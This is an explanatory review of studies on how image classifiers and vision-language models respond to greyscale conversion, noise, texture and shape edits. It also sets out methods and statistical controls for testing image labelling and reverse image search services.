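*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including greyscale, false colours and uniform noise. People remained more accurate on the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures. The 2018 finding that people cope much better with noise therefore no longer holds for the best networks, at least when people see each picture for only a fifth of a second. People might do better with more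 time.

The largest gains in robustness came from training on more pictures. Standard ImageNet training uses about a million, while the most robust networks were trained on between 14 million and 940 million. A very large collection from the web is also likely to contain greyscale photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures, so its accuracy on greyscale copies may partly come from having trained on similar pictures.

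Even where networks matched people's accuracy, they made errors on different pictures. The 2021 study measured this with error consistency, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If a person and a network are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of pictures. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that is possible:

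(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Agreement on 92% of pictures gives a score of only (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16 here. On the greyscale, false-colour and noise sets, the more accurate networks did not make errors more like people's. A network can therefore fail on noisy pictures that people recognise, even if it is more accurate overall. If people and a network were each right on 90% of pictures and their errors were unrelated, only people would be right on nine pictures in every hundred, and only the network on another nine.

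### Whether training on one noise helps against another

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues also trained new networks on altered pictures. A network trained on one kind of alteration became better than people at recognising pictures altered that way, but the skill did not carry over to other kinds. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two kinds look much alike to a person.

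Training on more kinds of alteration did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained two networks on eight kinds each, leaving uniform noise out of one network's training and salt-and-pepper noise out of the other's. Each network was right only 11 to 14% of the time on the noise left out of its training, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. This suggests that a company's labelling model may handle impulse noise poorly even if it was trained on Gaussian noise.

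However, the result does not hold for every kind of training. In the 2021 comparison, three networks trained on cropped, blurred and recoloured pictures did unusually well on uniform noise, even though they had not trained on it. These networks had also learned without labels, but Geirhos and colleagues found the same benefit in networks that learned with labels from similarly altered pictures, so the benefit came from the alterations. The 2018 networks had trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet, which may have made it harder for them to generalise. The experiments show that training on one kind of noise can fail to help against another, but they do not show that a network must train on every kind.

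Training against optimised perturbations has mixed effects. Hosseini and Poovendran applied their colour search to a network that a different team had trained to resist such perturbations, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, nearly as far as VGG16's. In the 2021 study, random damage did more harm to networks that had been trained more strongly against optimised perturbations. Turning pictures by 90 degrees halved such networks' accuracy. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that one such training method reduced label changes under very faint noise and other slight edits by about 40% on a smaller version of ImageNet. The size of the edit may explain the difference, since training that keeps the label stable under small changes does not necessarily help with much larger ones.

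### Greyscale and colour in current vision-language models

Since then, much of the testing has moved to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Google's AI Mode uses such a model to interpret uploaded pictures, so these models are closer to what today's services use than ResNet-50 is.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the fullest comparison of ordinary edits. Saxena and colleagues tested eleven open models from four families: Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Google's Gemma 3. They gave each model 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which tests general perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional knowledge. They altered the pictures in these questions in 49 ways, most at three strengths. The main results are averages over nine of the models, which have between 4 and 30 billion parameters,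 so larger commercial models may behave differently.

| Edit | Average drop on MMBench | Average drop on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Colours inverted, as in a negative | 10.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Picture turned upside down | 10.3 points | 4.2 points |

With clean pictures, the nine models answered between 85.3% and 90.7% of the MMBench questions correctly. The 3.2-point drop from greyscale conversion is much smaller than the loss of about 60 points in Goodman and Wei's four-animal network, but the tasks are very different. A model can often guess a multiple-choice answer from the question alone, and the models got about 41% of the MMBench questions right with no picture.

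Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide the drop by what the picture was worth. Seeing the pictures raised MMBench accuracy by 46.7 points on average. Greyscale conversion thus removed

3.2 / 46.7 = 6.9%

of the benefit of having a picture. On MMMU-Pro, where the benefit was 11.9 points, the figure is about 3%.

The average drop is the net result of changes in both directions. On MMBench, 4.6% of the answers went from right to wrong when the picture turned grey, and 1.5% went from wrong to right. A tester who counted only the failures would report a rate about 1.5 times the real loss in accuracy. These two figures give a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way for a single model with 869 questions, so a drop of 3.2 points is unlikely to be chance, but the 0.4 points on MMMU-Pro could easily be.

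Some of the loss may come from edits that remove or change what a question asks about, rather than from a failure of recognition. For example, nobody can reliably answer a question about colour from a grey copy. Edits can also change an image's style, and questions about style suffered most over all the edits, with an average drop of 5.3 points. Questions that compare attributes of objects came next, also at 5.3. The published breakdown is by type of question, not type of object, and combines all 133 settings, so it does not show which objects are hardest to recognise in grey.

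Inverting the colours did three times as much damage as removing them. Unlike greyscale conversion, inversion turns light areas dark and dark areas light. Similarly, in Van Heerden's 2013 tests of Google, shifting the hue caused many more missed copies than converting to greyscale did. The two systems may have failed for different reasons, but both results show that colour edits are not all equally mild.

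A grey picture can retain clues to the missing colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested five vision encoders (networks that turn pictures into numbers), including CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers tried to predict an object's usual colour from those numbers. With grey pictures, the predictions for all five encoders were right more often than the 13.98% expected from always guessing the most common colour, but significantly less often than with colour pictures. An encoder that has learned that bananas are usually yellow may therefore still connect a grey banana with yellow.

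Colour can also mislead a model. *ColorBench* (2025), a test of how vision-language models handle colour, found that models were sometimes more accurate on colour illusions and mimicry when given greyscale copies. In its robustness test, which changed the colours in images, powerful commercial models did worse than a model with only 7 billion parameters.

### Noise in current vision-language models

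The older networks lost much of their accuracy to noise. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common kinds of damage, probably because their huge training collections contain pictures damaged in these ways. Noise, blur and snow affected these models most.

Saxena and colleagues give figures for shot noise. At the heaviest setting, the average drops on MMBench were as follows.

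| Model family | Drop under heavy shot noise |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 points |
| Molmo2 | 5.6 points |
| InternVL3.5 | 12.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9 points |

At the lightest setting, the Qwen models lost only about half a point. Light Gaussian noise raised the average accuracy of the nine models by at most 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much.

Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and hue shifts never appear in the published MMBench lists of each model's five most harmful edits at each strength, so they must have done no more harm than the fifth edit listed. Salt-and-pepper noise in 4% of pixels therefore lowered the score of any of the nine models by at most 7.3 points. At the highest strengths (8% salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise with a σ of 25.5 and a hue shift of 90 degrees), none of these edits lowered any model's score by more than 12.7 points, or the largest Qwen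 model's score by more than 5.7 points.

These results make it doubtful that 4% impulse noise would cause a current model to mislabel nearly every picture, as Goodman and Wei reported for several labelling services in 2019. They do not show what would happen at 14.25%, the average density that caused Google's service to mislabel pictures in 2017, because the strongest setting here was 8%. A model may also pick "cat" correctly from four options when it would not have named the cat unprompted.

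Changes to the arrangement of pixels lowered the models' scores more than noise or colour edits did. The strongest setting of "upsample", which enlarges the picture sixfold, caused the largest drop for every model on MMBench, between 26 and 34 points. "Glass blur", which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points at its lightest setting, more than most of the strongest noise and colour edits. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this is because the encoders process a picture in small square patches, and these edits disturb the patterns inside the patches. If so, researchers who resize pictures while adding noise could mistake the effect of the resizing for the effect of the noise.

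In 30% of the combinations of model and edit on MMBench, accuracy did not fall steadily as the edit went from light to medium to heavy. Chance differences between sets of 869 answers could explain some of these cases. For shot noise, the average drops did grow with strength, from 0.5 to 2.2 to 5.1 points for the Qwen models. This supports the assumption behind the Washington team's stepwise search that more noise is generally worse, but only on average. A model may fail on a picture at one strength and succeed at the next.

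Saxena and colleagues also used the mCE score, but they divided by Gemma 3's errors instead of AlexNet's. The largest Qwen model scored 62.9% on MMBench. This cannot be meaningfully compared with ResNeXt-101's 62.2% on ImageNet-C, because the two scores use different reference models, pictures and tasks.

Asking a model to reason before answering does not reliably help. In *ColorBench*, reasoning steps made models more robust to changed colours. In *VLM-RobustBench*, however, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the average drop over all edits from about 1.9 to 2.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 2.5 to 3.2 for the 8-billion one. The second test includes many blurs and distortions, and reasoning can't restore detail that the vision encoder has lost, though it might help a model to discount an odd colour.

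### Changes that do not show in the answer

An edit can weaken a model's answer without changing it. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 vision-language models multiple-choice questions about pictures with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths, and examined how the models divided their confidence among the options. Mild damage could raise accuracy while making this division worse. For example, a model might give the right answer 90% confidence with a clean picture but 40% with a noisy one, with three other options at 20% each. The answer is still right, so accuracy does not change, but a little more noise could make it wrong. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which the models' predictions responded to damage, so their test is better for studying such changes than for estimating how common they are.

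Noise can also change the embeddings that image search relies on. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP encoders, which found that image damage draws embeddings closer together, both within and between classes, and that the effect grows with the damage. This leaves less room between pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, but it also brings pictures of different cats closer together, which could partly make up for it. The effect on a search depends on which distances shrink faster and on whether the pictures in the index are damaged too. In an ordinary reverse image search, only the query is noisy, so its embedding may move away from that of the clean copy in the index, even as the embeddings of noisy pictures move closer to one another.

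## Which visual features the models rely on

Converting a picture to greyscale or adding noise to it changes several things at once. A change in the label therefore does not show that the model relied on colour in the first case or on fine detail in the second.

Greyscale conversion and impulse noise each have several effects on a picture, any of which could change its label. Greyscale conversion removes colour, but it can also remove outlines, as with the red shape and green background that both turned into grey 95. It also produces a type of picture that may have been rare in the model's training data. Impulse noise hides fine detail, adds sharp-edged specks and lowers the contrast.

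A label can also stay the same even though the network uses the feature that was changed. Suppose a network gives "banana" 3 points for a curved shape and 3 points for yellow, while the next label has 2 points. If the banana is made grey, "banana" still wins by 3 to 2, although half of its original score came from colour. A tester who recorded only the top label would wrongly conclude that the network ignored colour.

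Researchers have tried to separate the effects of different visual features by making the features conflict, removing them one at a time, and training networks on pictures in which only one kind of feature was useful.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known experiment on conflicting features is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, scan a picture with small filters.

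The researchers began with colour pictures of 160 objects on white backgrounds, all of which four networks recognised. The networks recognised greyscale copies about equally well. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings of the edges. They may have needed texture, but the researchers pointed out that the unfamiliar style might have caused the failures, because the networks had never trained on silhouettes or line drawings.

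They therefore used a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, and made 1,280 pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. One picture showed a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. For each network and for a group of ten people, the researchers counted the answers that fitted either the shape or the texture, and calculated

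shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| Who or what answered | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81% |

The last row comes from a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the surface patterns of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helped to identify the object, so the network learned to use shape. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, not from the network's design.

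Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make a network learn whole shapes, because small patches are often enough to label them. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9×9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. Its top five labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of repainted pictures when they trained and tested the same design on those.

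Training on repainted pictures also helped against noise. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures had a corruption error of 66.2% for Gaussian noise and 68.1% for impulse noise, compared with 79.8% and 82.6% for the standard network, although it had trained on neither kind of noise. The researchers attribute this to noise easily spoiling texture while leaving an object's shape fairly stable. However, training only on repainted pictures raised the corruption error for out-of-focus blur from 74.7% to 88.8%.

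A preference for texture does not explain failures on greyscale pictures, because textures such as fur are still recognisable without colour. The networks that preferred texture did well on greyscale copies of colour pictures. That test was easy, though, because the objects had plain backgrounds and every network had already recognised them in colour.

### Removing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict experiment was biased against shape when it tested networks and towards shape when it tested people. The repainting program carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background with texture, while the shape occupied only part of the picture. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have prompted them to think of shape.

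They also object to the question, because a network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet manage well without texture when the two agree. They therefore measured how much accuracy a network lost when they weakened one feature and left the others mostly intact.

The researchers used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3×3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide, which break up the object but leave many of its parts whole. They also used a 6×6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide and break up the parts too. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second and choosing from a list of words instead of icons.

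The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

| Who or what answered | Large tiles shuffled | Small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. The twelve networks they tested kept 86% to 99% of their accuracy in greyscale, so colour was seldom essential. But most of their photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had recognised with high confidence, and such pictures may contain enough other clues to make up for missing colour.

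The 28% and 80% for the basic ResNet-50 are weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture than they appear, because the edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left 52% of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left only 18% of the shape. These two figures are not directly comparable either, because the shape measure compares edges at the same position and so counts an intact edge as lost if its tile has moved. Shuffling also creates new edges where tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits reduce a feature without fully removing it and can leave misleading traces.

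Comparisons within a column are safer, because the people and models were all tested on the same edit. Shuffling small tiles harmed the basic ResNet-50 much more than it harmed people. With modern training, the same network design kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy, so CNNs need not depend so heavily on local shape.

The researchers also weakened two features at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This result supports their ranking better than the single edits do, but it still depends on how thoroughly each edit removed its feature.

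The ranking also varied by subject. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls. Networks trained on medical pictures often lost a lot of accuracy when pictures were converted to greyscale, and networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. A labelling service for skin photographs could therefore respond to greyscale very differently from one for holiday photographs.

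The dispute is partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern with the same statistics throughout as texture, so a picture filled with bottles is a "bottle texture", even though it is full of bottle shapes. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repeated patterns and fine surface detail. A network that recognised a bottle by its neck could therefore appear to prefer texture in the Geirhos experiment and local shape in the Burgert one. In both experiments, though, changing how a ResNet-50 was trained made its results more like people's.

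### A critique of both experiments

Geirhos and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Burgert and colleagues. The closest thing to a reply is *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), in which another team, Kim, Lee and colleagues, criticise both experiments.

They found that people often could not identify the textures in the 1,280 conflict pictures. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but 0.29 for the textures. They also object to the shape share because it hides how often a network identifies either the shape or the texture correctly. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

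The list of permitted answers had a large effect too. If a network's first three labels for a picture are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the test permits only "cat" and "dog", its answer becomes "cat". With all of ImageNet's labels permitted, CNNs named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give shape shares of

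4 / (4 + 21) = 16% and 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%

for the same networks and the same pictures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. People recognise ten of these categories, such as clocks, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. Each test picture shows only one feature. A network's score for a picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so ranking the label second scores 1/2. Its texture preference is its average texture score divided by the sum of its average texture and shape scores.

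ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The new figure supports Burgert and colleagues, but it depends on the choice of categories, because the test compares how well the network recognises the shapes of some objects with how well it recognises the textures of others. The same network would have scored above 0.49 with harder shapes or more distinctive textures. The claim that older CNNs strongly prefer texture is therefore much less secure than it seemed in 2018, but there is still no neutral scale for measuring how much they use each feature.

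### Detail that people cannot see

Networks can also use patterns too fine or faint for people to notice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for such patterns with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. They made a coarse picture from the broader waves, up to a cutoff r, and a picture of fine detail from the rest.

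The researchers show eight photographs from CIFAR-10 for which r was 12. To a person, the coarse versions look almost the same as the originals, while the fine-detail versions are barely recognisable. A ResNet-18 labelled all eight originals and their fine-detail versions correctly, but got every coarse version wrong. The researchers selected these eight to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is.

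The same team also trained networks on only one part of each picture and tested them on whole pictures. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Radius r | Accuracy after training on the coarse part | Accuracy after training on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

A network trained on complete pictures reached 85.6%. Fine detail alone was almost useless for labelling new pictures. The networks trained on it labelled at least 94% of their training pictures correctly, but mostly because they had memorised them. Some of the failure may have occurred because the test pictures included the coarse part, which was absent from these networks' training pictures. The results suggest that fine detail usually adds to what a network learns from the coarse picture and only sometimes overrides it.

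Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reached a stronger conclusion with a different method. They define a feature f as any number computed from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

y · f(x)

is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst permitted small change δ to every picture, so that y · f(x + δ) is as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

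To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers built a training set in which those features were the only reliable clue to the label. For example, they took a photograph of a dog and added an optimised perturbation that made a standard network label it "cat". They then labelled the picture "cat" themselves, although people still saw a dog. They altered and relabelled the whole collection in this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

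| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the bottom row was right on 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, more than four times the rate for guessing. It could do this well only by learning from the perturbations. If every dog in training carries the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will call every dog in the test a cat.

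The result fits the idea that perturbations transfer between models because the models have learned similar features. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures to keep only the features that a robust network used. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly robust, so vulnerability to perturbations depends at least partly on the pictures and not only on the training method.

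Critics questioned how much this explanation accounts for. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) showed that perturbations can also carry traces of the visible features, which could have raised the scores for random labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the fixed labels control for this, because any visible features would then mislead the network. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that all had wrong labels, and it too learned to label new pictures. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. If he is right, the new network may have picked up some of what the first network had learned, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the photographs themselves.

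Some perturbations do not use non-robust features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that did not transfer to other models and from which a new network learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist, and add in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a network need not learn every useful non-robust feature in its training pictures.

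Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learned without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Results from networks trained with labels may therefore not hold for a search engine whose embeddings come from a network trained without them.

None of this explains why ordinary impulse noise led Google's service to label a picture of an antelope "ecosystem". An optimised perturbation reverses faint patterns so that they point to the wrong class, while random noise mostly covers them up. At 10% density, the noise also covers much of the detail that people can see, so the failure could have come from losing either the faint patterns or the visible detail.

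### Features in models trained with language

Newer models that learn from both pictures and text seem to use features more as people do. Of the twelve networks Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP matched people most closely. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and found a preference for shape in all three. Tests with the older conflict pictures had shown a clear preference in only one of them.

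*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested the effect of language more directly, using small pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Standard vision encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with guidance from language followed shape much more often. The test has the same weakness as the original conflict experiment, because repainting does not cleanly separate shape from texture.

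However, training on text may not be necessary for a preference for shape. Kim and colleagues also found this preference in DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without text. The amount and variety of the training pictures could matter as much as the accompanying text.

A model can prefer shape to texture and still recognise shapes poorly. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested leading models that can answer questions about pictures and found that they did much worse than people on both shapes and textures. The models did much better on the shapes of familiar objects than on abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect on both. The models seem to use learned information about the object as well as its outline. If so, a search assistant might still name a cat after an edit has removed its texture, but have more trouble with an unfamiliar logo.

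### Other reasons for a changed result

Even reliable knowledge of which features a model uses would not show why a live service's results changed. Four other explanations are plausible, and a tester could check a prediction from each.

A network may fail on grey photographs because it was trained on few of them, rather than because it relies on colour. Its errors can help to distinguish these explanations. If a tester recolours lemons green and limes yellow, a network that relies on colour should label the lemons as limes and the limes as lemons. A network that fails because the pictures are unfamiliar should make errors that have little to do with the new colours, much as ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

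If a network recovers after retraining on grey pictures, the task doesn't require colour, but the original network may still have used it. Retraining can change which features a network uses, as training on repainted pictures did for ResNet-50.

Many systems shrink uploaded pictures before the model receives them, and some may also smooth them. Wang and colleagues found that removing fine detail lowered an object detector's overall score from 35.6% to 27.5%, but the detector recognised some objects better in 1,684 of the 5,000 pictures. When a service smooths a noisy picture, the smoothing itself could therefore change the label.

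A tester could check for shrinking with two faint checkerboard patterns. In one, single pixels are alternately 10 steps brighter and 10 steps darker. In the other, the squares are two pixels wide. Both have a PSNR of

10·log10(255²/10²) = 28.1 dB

if no values hit the limits of 0 or 255. If the service halves the picture by averaging blocks of 2×2 pixels, the single-pixel pattern cancels out completely, while the wider one survives if its squares line up with the blocks. A label that changes only with the wider pattern would suggest that shrinking had removed the finer one. The model's apparent indifference to the finer pattern would then be no evidence about the features it had learned.

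To test the effect of smoothing, the tester could smooth a clean picture and upload it. If the new labels match those for the noisy picture, the loss of detail is enough to explain the change without the added specks. This test would not show whether the service applies a filter or the model depends on fine detail, because the result would be the same in either case. Only someone who could run the model without the filter could tell which explanation is right.

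The top label can change because the service's list of labels contains a better word for the edited picture. When a colour photograph of a cat is turned grey, "monochrome" may become the top label while the score for "cat" stays at 90%. If the service scores each label separately, as Google's did in the antelope example, the score for "cat" should fall when the model relies on colour. A tester should record all the scores and check whether the new label is true of the edited picture. If the service hides labels that score below a cut-off, a missing "cat" could mean anything from a slight drop in the score to a complete failure to recognise the cat.

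The search index contained many black-and-white pictures. An engine can return unrelated old photographs without having become worse at recognising the query. As with false alarms in copy detection, the number of wrong results grows with the number of black-and-white pictures in the index, even with the same model, query and cut-off.

The true copy is the best thing to check here. If it still appears with a high score alongside unrelated grey pictures, the index is a likely cause. If it no longer appears, the edit has probably moved the query's code too far from the copy's. Van Heerden's black-and-white searches in 2013 mostly fit the first pattern, since Google still found a true copy for nearly every picture. With a downloaded model, a researcher could also run the same grey queries against two indexes, one with the grey pictures and one without. If the wrong results disappear when the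 grey pictures are removed and the true copies then rank first, the engine did not need colour to find them.

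## What such tests can and cannot establish

A changed label or a missing search result can be evidence for several claims, and the stronger ones need more support. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The service can fail on an edited picture | One picture, with the answers for its clean and edited versions |
| Such failures are frequent | Many pictures from a named collection, which the tester chose before seeing any results |
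| This edit causes the failures | Repeated searches with the clean picture, at the same time as the edited ones |
| The model relies on a particular visual feature | Further edits that separate this feature from rival explanations |
| Users suffer harm | A trial in which people do a real task with clean or edited pictures |

One example is enough to show that a small change to a picture can alter a service's results, but failing to find one proves little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

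A test can show that an edit causes failures without showing which feature is responsible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise states that a trial of an AI tool can establish an effect without revealing how it came about, and that the effect may not hold for other versions of the system.

To measure harm, a researcher could give people a photograph with a false caption and ask them to check it with a search engine. The researcher would randomly assign each person either the clean photograph or the grey one. If 80% of people given the clean photograph recognise that the caption is false, each group would need about 290 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70% with the grey one. The researcher would also have to find out how often people encounter such pictures. The trial could reveal harm even if nobody knew which feature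 caused it.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends that a paper state the level of its claim and why the evidence does not yet support a stronger one. Papers on edited pictures would benefit from doing this too.

### Controls

Searching for the same unaltered picture twice is the most useful control and takes the least effort. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used this method for text searches in 2012 and 2013. They ran two identical browsers at the same time and treated any difference between the results as noise.

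On Google, the two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.998. This index is the number of results on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten that differ in one result score 9/11 = 0.82, so the lists nearly always held the same results. Their order was less stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs of results in the same order on both lists, minus the share in opposite order. A list of ten has 45 pairs, so 0.88 means that about 2.7 pairs were in opposite order. Nobody had edited anything, so a tester who counted every change of order as an effect of editing would have been wrong.

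*Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) explains that image search engines try out different rankings, so identical searches under the same conditions can return different results.

Testers need to compare the search for an edited picture with a new search for the unedited one, not with the search used to select it. They sensibly select only pictures that the engine finds before editing. But if an engine finds each picture in a random 90% of searches, it will miss about 10% of the selected pictures next time, whether or not they have been edited.

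A test of an optimised perturbation also needs random noise of equal size, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether the optimisation contributed anything. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compared random and optimised verses of the same distortions, including artificial snow. The random versions hardly affected the classifiers, and light optimised snowflakes exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snowfall. If the tester also stretches the picture, as in the 2021 test with faces, the comparison needs a picture that has only been stretched.

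People should judge the changed pictures without having seen the originals, because anyone who knows that a picture shows an antelope will find the antelope in it. They should also judge some unchanged pictures, to show how often people make mistakes even without the changes.

The tester should also fix the criterion of success in advance. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks for this wherever feasible. A tester could count a changed top label, the loss of all the original labels, a changed best guess or a missing copy. If each had an independent 5% chance of changing for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one would change is

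1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%.

### Raising the noise until the label changes

Impulse noise at 100% density replaces every pixel value, so nothing of the photograph remains, but a service may still return labels. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) sent a single white pixel to a commercial labelling service. It returned labels including "microwave oven" and "sky", with confidence scores ranging from 51 to 95%.

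Every service must fail at some noise density between a clean picture and pure noise. A tester who raises the density until the label changes will therefore reach a success rate of 100% against any service, however good it is, so only the density at which it fails is informative.

Specialists check their own tests by allowing unlimited changes to the picture. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) quotes a checklist which states that "with unbounded distortion, any attack should eventually reach 100% success". The developers of AI-Guardian, a defence against optimised perturbations, had reported attack success rates below 30% even when the changes could be twice the full range of brightness. An attacker with that much freedom could replace the picture with another one, so the low rates pointed to a weak test rather than a strong defence.

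A report is more useful if it gives the failure rate at every strength of change, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does, because results at a single strength can mislead. To test noise, the tester makes one version of each picture at each noise density and uploads them all, even after one has made the service fail. The report should also show how often people fail on the same pictures. If the service fails on 60% of pictures at a density where people fail on 3%, the gap is worth reporting, but if people also fail on 60%, the pictures are too noisy.

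### What five, fifty or 120 searches can show

A failure rate from a small sample is only an estimate. For a share p among n independent pictures, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. In the small trial with faces in 2021, TinEye still found three of the five altered pictures. The interval runs from 23 to 88%, so the engine's true rate could have been poor or good. In the larger trial, Google found 18 of 50, which gives 24 to 50%. If an engine fails on none of 50 pictures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

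The confidence interval accounts only for chance in the selection of pictures. In the 2017 noise test, all 100 pictures failed, which gives an interval of 96 to 100%. But the team had raised the noise until each picture failed, and no formula corrects for that procedure.

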